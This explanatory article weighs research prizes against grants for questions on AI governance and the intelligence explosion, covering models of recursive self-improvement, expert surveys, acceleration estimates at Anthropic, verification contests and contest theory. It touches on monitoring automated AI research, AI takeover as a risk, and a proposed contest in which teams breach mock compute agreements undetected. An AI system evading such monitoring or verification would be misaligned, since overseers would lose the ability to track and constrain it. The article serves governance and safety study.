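# Research prizes for work on AI governance and the intelligence explosion

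## What a research prize is, and what an intelligence explosion is

A research prize is money that a funder gives for a piece of research after seeing the result. In artificial intelligence (AI), funders and individual writers have offered prizes, from a few hundred dollars to an advertised $1.5 million, for work on how fast AI might improve itself and how societies should govern it. AI governance means the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. Much of this work consists of arguments, forecasts and models, so these prizes are harder to judge than, say, a prize for a faster engine, which judges can test by running it.

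### Prizes, grants and the risk of failure

The funder of an inducement prize promises money for work that nobody has done yet, and pays only the winning entries. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel Prize, rewards existing work that the funder did not call for in advance. A grant-maker pays before the work starts, based on a proposal or a track record. Many contests split their prize pool, the total money on offer, among several awards, so individual awards can be modest even when the advertised pool is large.

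These arrangements put the risk of failure on different people. When a grant project fails, the funder has already spent the money. Under an inducement prize, most of the loss falls on the entrants, who put in their own or their employer's time and get nothing unless they win. The funder still risks that good researchers will stay away, that the judges will choose badly, or that the rules will require it to pay the best entrant in a weak field. With a recognition prize, the researcher took the risk long ago, perhaps on someone else's grant or salary, and the funder risks little beyond honouring a result that later turns out to be wrong.

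A recent grant shows the difference in practice. On 11 August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced a project with an initial grant of $875,000, in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Its partner is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, whose support IST's chief executive acknowledged. The project concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build their own successors. IST says there are no agreed signals for when this should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development. Krystal Jackson, formerly of a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley, leads the project and intends to write guidance with developers and researchers. IST's record may well have counted, since the Future of Life Institute (2025)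 had listed an earlier grant to it of $242,981.

If Jackson's team finds no workable signals, the funder bears the loss, because it will still have paid the salaries. In a hypothetical alternative, a funder puts the same $875,000 into a contest for the best set of signals, with a first prize of $400,000 and several smaller awards. A team that spends $40,000 worth of time on its entry needs a one-in-ten chance of the first prize to break even on that prize alone. If thirty teams do this, they spend $1.2 million worth of time between them in pursuit of $875,000, and most of them win nothing. On paper, the funder gets more labour than it pays for. But a sensible team might stay out, or spend only a weekend on its entry. Economists study this choice in their models of contests.

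Money aside, grants and contests suit different people. Jackson's plan depends on cooperation from AI companies, independent evaluators and government bodies, which an unpaid contestant with no standing would have trouble getting. But a grant-maker has to know whom to fund, or at least whose proposal to believe, while a contest can bring in someone the funder had never heard of.

### How AI research could feed on itself

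The idea of an intelligence explosion dates back to at least 1964, when I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote that after the first smarter-than-human machine "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes him. Today the term means a feedback loop in which AI systems that do AI research compress years of AI progress into months or less. Some economic models predict compression on that scale, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the August announcement, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute spoke of years compressed into days, but he offered no model for that figure.

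Toner and colleagues divide research at an AI company into engineering tasks (writing the code for an experiment, monitoring a run, fixing bugs) and scientific tasks (thinking up hypotheses, designing experiments, deciding which ideas deserve computing time). AI systems have so far helped most with engineering, especially coding. Each new generation of models can take over some tasks that used to require a person. Researchers then get through more experiments, find improvements sooner and train a better model, which can take over more tasks. If this continued until AI systems did the scientific work too, the speed of research would depend on how good a company's AI systems were, how many copies it could run and how much computing power was left for their experiments, rather than on how many good researchers it could hire.

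AI R&D automation is the share of AI research and development that AI systems do instead of people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean full automation, with no human intervention. Some companies apply the phrase to any feedback from AI into making better AI, as the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) points out, and by that standard it has been going on for years. A claim that recursive self-improvement "has begun" may therefore mean that AI research and development is fully automated, or only that AI contributes to it.

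Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on two quantities. Let *g* be the factor by which one step of AI improvement speeds up research, and let *h* be the factor by which the next step of the same size is harder to find. If the first step takes 12 months, the step that comes *n* steps later takes 12 × (*h*/*g*)ⁿ months. With *g* = 2 and *h* = 1.5, the steps take 12 months, then 9, then just under 7, and keep shrinking. Any number of steps would fit within four years, which means the model stops being believable some time before then. With *g* = 1.2 and the same *h*, the steps take 12 months, then 15, then almost 19. Every step still arrives sooner than it would have without AI, but there is no explosion.

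In this sum, *h* represents diminishing returns, and scarce computing power holds down *g*. An AI system that writes code instantly must still wait while experiments run on the company's chips. If that waiting takes up half of a project's time, instant coding and analysis can at most double the pace. *g* could rise as AI systems take over the choice of experiments and waste fewer of them, and *h* could jump once the easy ideas run out. The sum also leaves out outside help. A company that buys more chips every year can speed up even with a weak loop. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR in July 2026, discussed a formal model of whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

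Experts mostly accept that an intelligence explosion is possible, but they disagree about how fast and how far automation will go. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 AI experts surveyed in 2025 said automating AI research could lead to an explosion. The sample was small, and saying that an explosion could happen doesn't mean thinking it likely. At the Georgetown workshop, some participants with strong views expected rapid progress to very high automation, while others expected slower progress and an early plateau.

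By late 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of AI research under human direction, and the most detailed public evidence came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research, meaning, as the Los Angeles Times explained, that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. On 5 November METR published an outside estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, that the true multiple could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Five days later Anthropic declared in a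 stock-market filing that it had met its own threshold, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. According to the filing, quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner also cites the system card (a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model. In that document, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical about an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly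 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argued partly from the absence of any visible runaway acceleration, and METR's figures, which include unreleased models, have since weakened that part of his case. They do not affect his argument that each gain is harder to achieve than the last.

### Judging whether research was useful

How strong the loop is and what governments should do about it are strategic questions. These are questions whose answers would change what funders, governments or AI companies should do, and they usually have no agreed test for a right answer. A mathematics contest can have a verifiable criterion, a condition for winning that outsiders can check without relying on a judge's opinion, such as whether a proof is valid. There is no such check for an essay on when to pause AI development.

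New evidence doesn't necessarily settle the disagreement. Toner and colleagues warn that the rival views rest on different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not decide between them, and the
 responses to METR's report support that warning. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted superintelligence by 2030 and put METR's doubling first among his evidence that AI is already speeding up AI progress. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, called the same doubling good evidence of "weak recursion", in which a technology is used to make more of itself, as smiths used iron tools to make iron. He saw almost no evidence that AI systems could plan and carry out the development of their successors on their own. He also pointed out that METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training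 models as the cause, while companies had enormously expanded the computing power for running them. Patel and Ball would probably mark the same contest entry on the speed of AI progress differently, because each would judge it in good faith from his own credences, the probabilities he assigns to the claims in dispute.

Much of the relevant evidence is also private. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. An essayist outside the company has to work from what remains, some of which can mislead. For example, Anthropic staff reported in informal polls that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain isn't the whole company's. Even full access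 doesn't guarantee agreement. METR saw the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it still thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Nobody can tell how useful an essay is just by reading it, so an evaluator has to look at the prize's results, and there are four practical tests. The easiest to apply is the number and quality of entries. Any organiser can count submissions, but a hundred weak essays may be worth less than two good ones, and assessing quality requires judges, whom the organiser usually picks.

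Later use by others is harder to fake. It means that people with no stake in the contest cite a winning paper, build on its model or adopt its definitions. Such use takes years to appear, and some of it results from the publicity of winning.

People ask strategic questions to make better decisions, so the closest measure of an answer's success is whether it changed any. Jackson's project, which aims to provide guidance, would meet this test if an AI company or a government adopted her signals and acted on them. But decision-makers rarely record why they changed course, and a persuasive essay can lead them to make worse decisions.

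The remaining test is the number of people drawn into the field. A student who enters a contest, loses and then spends ten years on AI governance may matter more than the winning essay. Measuring this requires tracking all the entrants, including those who lost, long after the prize money has been paid.

All four tests overstate a prize's merit unless the evaluator also considers its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened with the prize and what would have happened without it. Suppose a contest attracts 60 essays, and 45 of the authors would have published much the same thing anyway. The prize has then produced 15 essays, minus whatever work those 15 authors gave up to write them, which might have been better. A recognition prize has no effect on the winning research itself, which came first, unless the researcher was already hoping for such an award. The same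 problem arises with grants, since a funder may pay for a project that another funder would have supported. Nobody can observe the world without the prize, so an evaluator needs a stand-in for it, such as researchers whom a lottery kept out of the contest, or a similar field without a prize.

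## Which open questions a prize can pay for

In September 2026 a group of 22 researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives policymakers three priorities: to get visibility into how far AI companies have automated their research, to develop ways to steer or constrain any explosion, and to prepare society for its effects. These are policy recommendations rather than contest questions, but a government that tried to follow them would soon run into questions nobody can yet answer, and a prize might pay someone to answer them.

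### What governments would need to work out

AI companies use their newest systems in-house before anyone outside sees them, which makes an intelligence explosion hard to monitor. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report standard indicators to governments and auditors. Some indicators would help to estimate how likely an explosion is, some would help to detect one that had started, and others would show how closely people oversee the AI systems doing the research. Nobody has settled which indicators to collect. AI systems wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, but Claude leads only 26% of its research, so a regulator who counted code would think automation was much further along than one who counted whole pieces of work. Chan and colleagues also leave a precise working definition of an intelligence explosion to future work, so it isn't yet clear what the indicators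 should detect.

Steering or constraining an explosion is harder. Governments could require companies to take safety measures before continuing, make them run automated research on isolated networks, or prepare to pause particular jobs in particular data centres. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary page from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Chan works, adds the option of limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. Each of these measures needs a threshold, a way to check compliance, and some protection against abuse, since a badly written rule could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

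Chan and colleagues mention prizes in this part of the agenda, alongside tax incentives, allocations of computing power and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet). They have in mind safety research and useful applications, such as treatments for neglected diseases, where existing incentives fall short. They do not propose prizes for answers to their own policy questions.

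Preparing society mostly means starting early enough. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to patients one at a time. Governments would therefore need to know which defences take longest to build. The paper also calls for emergency plans, safeguards that keep governments' AI systems within the law, and AI tools that citizens can use to detect and contest abuses.

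Eighteen months earlier, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) had drawn up a wider list in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and they call the developments that would then force hard-to-reverse decisions "grand challenges". Besides a takeover by AI systems, these include a takeover by the people who control them, new weapons of mass destruction, a race for resources in space, and AI systems that might deserve moral consideration. They also argue against the common view that everything depends on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend) and that aligned AI would solve the other problems for us.

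A funder can use MacAskill and Moorhouse's reply to that view to choose which questions to fund. If a trustworthy future AI system could answer a question better and still in time, a prize today buys a worse answer. The case for paying now is strongest when a challenge arrives early or the chance to act ends early, and they discuss both possibilities. Rules for resources in space might qualify if whoever gets there first could keep what they take.

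### Where researchers disagree

There isn't much point in a prize for something everybody already accepts, so expert disagreement is a rough guide to which answers would matter. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from AI companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. (Semafor's figure of 23 out of 25 experts may well come from the same interviews, in which case the two are not independent evidence.)

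Participants disagreed more about how AI would get there. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Eleven participants brought up computing power as a possible limit, and five brought up data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that AI systems could easily produce many ideas and that the hard part would be telling the good ones from the bad.

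The answer would change what a government does. If the company researchers are right, reporting rules and emergency plans may have to be ready within a few years. If the sceptical academics are right, some of the effort spent preparing them would do more good elsewhere.

Part of the split may reflect where these people work. One participant said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion in academic circles risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some of the more sceptical participants pointed out that AI companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. A contest organiser who chose judges only from AI companies, or only from universities, would bias the judging towards one side.

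On policy, participants disagreed about red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers when an AI system crosses them. A forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it is supposed to track. Others worried that an early line could block harmless progress and a late one would be useless. Almost all favoured transparency measures. Many also expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves, though the paper's figures are not quite consistent. The abstract gives 17 of 25, which also counts systems kept by governments, while the results section gives half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly.

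Twenty-two participants discussed what would change their minds, which may be the most useful part of the interviews for someone designing a prize. They mentioned AI systems that write 10,000 lines of code without an error, complete 40-hour tasks, or make AI researchers ten times as productive. A prize for good evidence on one of these would at least address something that people on one side had already said mattered to them.

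The sample can't show how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of their 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. One author coded the themes, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts. The answers do show where opinions differ, at least as of 2025.

### The returns to software research

Much of the argument about speed depends on a number called *r*, the returns to software research. Software here means algorithms, training methods, data and everything else that improves an AI system apart from more or better chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define *r* as the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort behind it doubles. When software doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or the AI researchers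 get better by an equivalent amount.

Their toy model starts with a fixed stock of chips running one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers can write in three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but progress slows because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, while the workforce only doubles.

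Now suppose the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half. This is again the feedback loop with *g* = 2 and *h* = 1.5. Each wait is three quarters as long as the last, and in the model efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the workforce is twice as large. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2. (So *g* is 2 and *h* is 2^(1/*r*).) If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more if it is below 1. The slowing example has an *r* of about 0.63 and the accelerating one an *r* of about 1.7.

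Software could still improve very quickly if *r* is below 1. Suppose that software is doubling every month when AI systems take over all of AI research, and that *r* is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, yet software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. So a government would need to know more than whether *r* exceeds 1.

A researcher can estimate *r* from history by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of the effort that went into it. For computer algorithms in general, Forethought divides a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of US programmers and computer science graduates, which gives an *r* of about 4. It warns readers to be especially skeptical of that figure. The research group Epoch AI estimated 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. Eth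 and Davidson estimated roughly 1 to 4 for AI software, then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because chips grew more plentiful throughout the historical period, which would not happen in a pure software explosion. That adjustment is a judgement call, and it moves the low end of the range from steady progress to a clear slowdown.

Newer estimates have not settled the matter. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values at which progress would slow down.

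Chan and colleagues also work out what the central values would mean for timing. They write *r* as *λ*/*β*, where *λ* measures how much faster progress gets as research labour grows and *β* measures how much harder progress gets as software improves. Once AI systems do all the research, labour grows in step with software, and software's growth rate is proportional to its level raised to the power *λ* − *β*. Averaging across the subfields gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

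The calculation uses a value of *λ* above 1, which looks odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, yet the same paper warns that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If *λ* were 1 and *r* stayed at about 1.39, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. A prize for the best estimate of *r* alone would therefore leave part of the timing uncertain.

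Several kinds of data would narrow the range:

- **Running costs.** Existing estimates use the computing power needed to train a system to a given level. The number of AI researchers that a company can deploy depends more directly on the computing power needed to run them, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar.
- **Chips.** Computing power grew along with research effort, so some of the credit that goes to researchers may belong to chips. This would make the true *r* lower.
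- **Later improvements.** Most estimates leave out gains made after a model's main training run, such as better tools and further tuning. Including them could make *r* higher.
- **Research effort.** Ho and Whitfill counted the authors of published papers, which can err in either direction. Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide research spending between people, experiments and the running of AI researchers.

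Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve on them. For instance, a company might give similar teams different amounts of computing power for the same problem and compare their progress.

Such an experiment would also help to measure how much a shortage of computing power would hold back a huge AI workforce. Economists use a parameter, *ρ*, to describe how well one input can replace another. It is negative when the two inputs depend on each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the case of *ρ* = −0.2, in which an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. This ceiling is very sensitive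 to *ρ*. If labour and computing power have equal weight, it is a factor of 32 at −0.2, 4 at −0.5 and more than 1,000 at −0.1. Forethought quotes Epoch as saying that it knows of no good estimate of *ρ*.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the question in their title, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using two versions of an economic model and data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence to mean that software alone could not drive an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do.

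All of this holds the stock of chips fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, drop that restriction and let better software help to design better chips, while a richer economy pays for more research. The January draft, *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), has the condition for explosive growth as an equation:

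*f*(output) + *f*(software)/*β*(software) + *f*(hardware)/*β*(hardware) + *f*(general)/(*α* × *β*(general)) > 1

Each *f* is the share of tasks that AI can automate in that part of the economy, "general" stands for all other research, and *α* is the share of income that goes to labour. Each *β* measures how steeply returns diminish. If AI automates all of software research and nothing else, the condition reduces to 1/*β*(software) > 1, which is the same as *r* > 1 when *λ* is 1. In the draft, *β* is about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research, so fully automating software research alone brings the sum to about 1, the threshold. Also automating 5% of the tasks everywhere else raises it to about 1.33 if *α* is 0.6. Most of the increase comes from chip research, where returns have diminished very slowly. In the later version's simulation, the same mix of automation leads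 within six years to a singularity, a point at which growth becomes infinite in the model.

*r* still matters in this wider model. If *β*(software) were 1.5 instead of 1, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.67, the same automation would give a sum just below 1. The draft also assumes that very fast progress on some tasks can make up for slow progress on others, which Davidson and colleagues call a strong assumption. They later found that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. A prize entry on this question would need to estimate several numbers, including the returns to software, which the draft names as a gap for future research.

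### Sorting the questions by what judges can check

These questions differ a lot in how far a contest could check the answers.

| How far judges could check | Question | What they could look at |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | Can outside readings from a data centre reveal what kind of job it is running? | Accuracy on jobs that entrants have not seen |
| Fully | How long a task will AI systems complete by a set date? | A measurement that an independent group publishes on that date |
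| Partly | How large is *r*? | The data, the code and predictions of future efficiency gains |
| Partly | Can AI labour make up for scarce chips? | The results of new experiments |
| Partly | Which indicators should companies report? | Whether two auditors arrive at the same number |
| Hardly at all | When should a government slow AI research down? | Facts, legal claims and consistency |
| Hardly at all | What do people owe to AI systems that might have moral standing? | Consistency |

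Verification technology is the best example of a problem where success can be verified. If two countries agreed to limit automated AI research, each would want proof that the other was complying. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, then took up the problem. According to IFP, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, even by some optimistic measures. Its report recommends prize competitions that philanthropists would fund and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead. IFP thinks prizes suit technical problems where the goal is clear but no single team or approach is obviously the best to fund.

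IFP describes two kinds of contest. In the simpler kind, the funder specifies a problem and pays whoever credibly solves it, without providing hardware or money up front. One possible problem is to work out what sort of job a data centre is running from readings such as its power draw. Judges could run various jobs, give entrants the readings without saying which job produced them, and count the correct answers. However, a country that wanted to cheat would disguise its jobs, so a high score on undisguised ones might not show that a method could detect cheating.

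IFP's more ambitious contest tries to deal with this. Each team would get a budget, a small computing cluster and a series of mock agreements about how to use it. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught, or that proved another team had broken one. A successful breach would expose a real weakness, but if no team managed one, a national intelligence service still might. The contest would also be expensive, since IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. Because the funders would pay for hardware and budgets up front, they would carry much of the same risk as with a grant.

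Verification is a narrow field, but S. 3809, a US Senate bill, would direct the National Science Foundation to run AI prize competitions in areas from cybersecurity to cancer. The competitions would have published success metrics and validation protocols.

Forecasts can also have a verifiable criterion, and they could settle a current disagreement about how quickly the length of tasks AI systems can complete is doubling. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from METR's finding that it has doubled about every three months since 2024, while IFP uses a doubling time of roughly seven months. Over two years, the faster rate makes tasks 256 times longer and the slower one about 11 times longer, so a contest could pay whoever came closest, provided METR could still measure tasks that long. The worry about red lines applies here too, because entrants would be forecasting a test result, and the length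 of a software task may not track the ability to choose good experiments. Contest theory deals with what happens when prizes reward the part of a job that is easy to measure.

Judges can only partly check estimates and models. In a contest on *r*, they could rerun each entrant's code, see whether small changes in the assumptions overturned the result, and hold back recent data to test its predictions. They shouldn't simply reward the narrowest range, since that would encourage overconfidence. Researchers have checked models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, but judges couldn't test the most important step, which is extending them to the far faster growth of an intelligence explosion. A good entry might show that *r* has been well above 1 in language models since 2020 but leave open whether it would stay there with a million AI researchers and no new chips. An AI company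 might help such a contest more by releasing figures on its research spending than by adding to the prize pool.

Judges of institutional design proposals mostly have to rely on their own opinions. Suppose an entrant proposes a speed limit on AI progress, with an independent board that can pause work at any company. Judges could check whether the board would be legal and whether the proposal says who appoints it. They could also have former officials play through a simulated crisis, as Chan and colleagues suggest governments do for an intelligence explosion in general, and see whether the board acts in time or a player finds a way to use it against a rival company. But judges couldn't learn from the simulation whether a real government would obey the board, or whether slowing AI would be worth the delay in medical cures.

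A funder could split such a question up and offer separate prizes for the parts that can be checked, such as how quickly an outside auditor could notice that a company's research had sped up, or how long a regulator takes to act on a warning. Entrants could support their answers with records from audits and past emergencies. Someone would still have to weigh a slower arrival of new medicines against a lower chance of catastrophe, and people who agreed on every estimate could weigh them differently.

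## What contest theory predicts

A funder with a strategic question has to choose between a prize and a grant. If it chooses a prize, it must also decide how many people can enter and how to split the money. Economists have modelled all of these choices, but nearly all of their models assume that the funder will recognise the best entry. That assumption is the one most likely to fail for a strategic question, though each model has other weaknesses too.

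### Prizes, patents and contracts

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts as ways to pay for inventions. The wiki page *Prizes vs Patents* sums up this line of work as showing that the best mechanism depends on what the funder knows.

Suppose a government wants a cheaper water filter. If it relies on patents, it doesn't need to know what the filter is worth, because inventors judge the market themselves and customers pay them through a monopoly price. If it signs a research contract, it has to know which team is good and roughly what the work should cost, but it can avoid duplicated work by hiring just one team. If it offers a prize, it doesn't need to know who will succeed or how, but it has to set the reward in advance, so it needs a fair idea of what the filter is worth. Nobody will enter if the reward is too small, while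 too large a reward will draw too many teams into duplicating each other's work.

Grants count as contracts in this comparison, as they do in *Incentives for innovation* (Clancy and Moschini 2013). So the choice between a grant and a prize depends largely on whether the funder knows more about the researchers or about the value of the answer.

Patents don't help with strategic questions, since nobody can own the idea that governments should pause AI research at a certain threshold. A prize might reach a stranger with a good answer, such as an arms-control lawyer who has never written about AI, but the funder can hardly know the value of that answer beforehand. A finding that *r* is 0.7 rather than 1.4 might redirect a government's policy, or no government might read it. Prizes for filters are also much easier to judge, because anyone can see whether a filter works. Maurer and Scotchmer hold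 that incentive mechanisms such as patents and prizes can be compared only within specific creative environments, so a prize's success with filters is weak evidence of how one would do with strategy papers.

### How much work a prize buys

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model of effort in contests in 1980. Each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of everything the entrants spend, as if every dollar's worth of work bought one raffle ticket. If one entrant spends *x*, the others together spend *S*, and the prize is *V*, that entrant's expected profit is

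*V* × *x*/(*x* + *S*) − *x*

It pays to keep working until one more dollar of work adds only one dollar of expected winnings, which happens when *V* × *S*/(*x* + *S*)² = 1. With *n* identical entrants, *S* is (*n* − 1) × *x*, and the equation gives

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

For a prize of $20,000 the results are as follows.

| Entrants | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to gain, after costs |
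|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 | $1,800 | $18,000 | $200 |
| 100 | $198 | $19,800 | $2 |

Increasing the number of entrants from ten to 100 adds only $1,800 of work in total. At $50 an hour, each person would work 36 hours in a field of ten, but only about four in a field of 100. If the question is about AI governance, entrants would spend most of those four hours reading the same background papers.

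In the earlier example of a hypothetical $875,000 contest, thirty teams spent $40,000 each, so the funder got more labour than it paid for. The model predicts that they would spend less. If the whole sum were a single prize, thirty identical teams that did this calculation would spend about $28,000 each, or $846,000 together, which is slightly less than the prize.

A grant has an advantage over a prize when the work is expensive and one team has to do all of it. In this model, an entrant spends at most a quarter of the prize, and spends that much only when there are two entrants. A $20,000 grant can pay for a $20,000 experiment, but a prize would have to be at least $80,000 for an entrant to spend that much. The experiments that Ho and Whitfill want, in which similar teams get different amounts of computing power, are therefore poorly suited to a contest unless someone else pays for the computing.

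Tullock's model assumes that entrants are equally able, don't mind risk, know how many rivals they have and care only about the money. People who write about AI strategy often also want a publication or a job, and some would have written the paper anyway. They may well work harder than the model predicts, but then less of that work is due to the prize. The model also predicts only how many hours entrants put in, not how good their answers are, which is what a funder cares about.

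### When a crowd helps

A larger field also gives the funder more entries to choose from. If the quality of an entry is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected quality of the best of *n* entries is *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 0.5 for a single entry, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for 100. Going from 10 entrants to 100 therefore improves the expected winner by 0.08 if each entrant tries as hard as before, but in Tullock's contest each would put in only about a ninth as much effort. Whether the larger field is better depends on how much of an entry's quality comes from effort rather than luck.

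*Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) puts both effects into one model and distinguishes three kinds of project. In an expertise-based project, such as adapting a known chemical process to a new factory, entrants differ in how much they already know, and luck plays no part. In a trial-and-error project, entrants run many experiments and submit the best result. In an ideation project, such as designing a logo, entrants are equally capable, but none of them knows the judge's taste.

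Most essay contests look like ideation projects, in which an entry's quality is a fixed baseline plus *θ* × ln(effort) plus a random term with spread *μ*, representing how well the entry happens to fit the judge's taste. Each entrant's effort shrinks in proportion to (*n* − 1)/*n*², as in Tullock's contest, while the best of *n* random terms grows by *μ* × ln(*n*). Going from 10 entrants to 100 therefore lowers the quality of the best entry by about 2.2 × *θ* through reduced effort and raises it by about 2.3 × *μ* through greater variety. If *θ* and *μ* are equal, the two effects nearly cancel. If luck matters twice as much as effort, the larger field is clearly better. If effort matters twice as much as luck, the model supports at most two entrants, because with a third everyone would expect to lose money.

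Terwiesch and Xu conclude that a funder who cares only about the best entry should let everyone enter. This always holds for ideation and trial-and-error projects, but it holds for expertise-based projects only under a further condition. If the funder cares about the average entry, open entry is a mistake for all three. A research department would rather have one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than 101 good ones. A funder who hopes its contest will draw capable people into AI governance has different priorities, because a hundred hasty essays by people who never return do nothing for that aim.

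They also compare contests with in-house research, which is similar to grant-funded research. For trial-and-error work, a contest is better only if outsiders are cheaper, because the funder can run the same experiments itself. For the other two kinds, a contest can be worth it even if outsiders cost more, because the crowd may include a genius or simply be more varied. By this reasoning, a funder should hire a team to rerun a model of *r* under a thousand different assumptions, and hold a contest for new indicators of an intelligence explosion.

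The model requires a clearly described problem and a quality that can be measured on a single scale, and many strategic questions have neither. The random term is a bigger problem. In an ideation project, it represents how well an entry fits the judge's taste, so the entry the judge likes best is by definition the best one. That is reasonable for a logo, but the judges of an essay on when to pause AI development could love a wrong answer. In that case, having more entrants mostly raises the chance that some entry will please the judges.

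Suppose that, in the earlier calculation, the panel picks the best entry three times in ten and otherwise chooses at random. The expected quality of its winner is 0.62 with ten entries and 0.65 with 100. A funder with only two entries and a perfect judge would do better, with an expected quality of 0.67. Experiments have measured how much real judges disagree. Reading 100 entries is also expensive. If three judges each spend an hour on every entry, at $100 an hour, the judging costs $30,000, more than the prize.

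### Limiting entry

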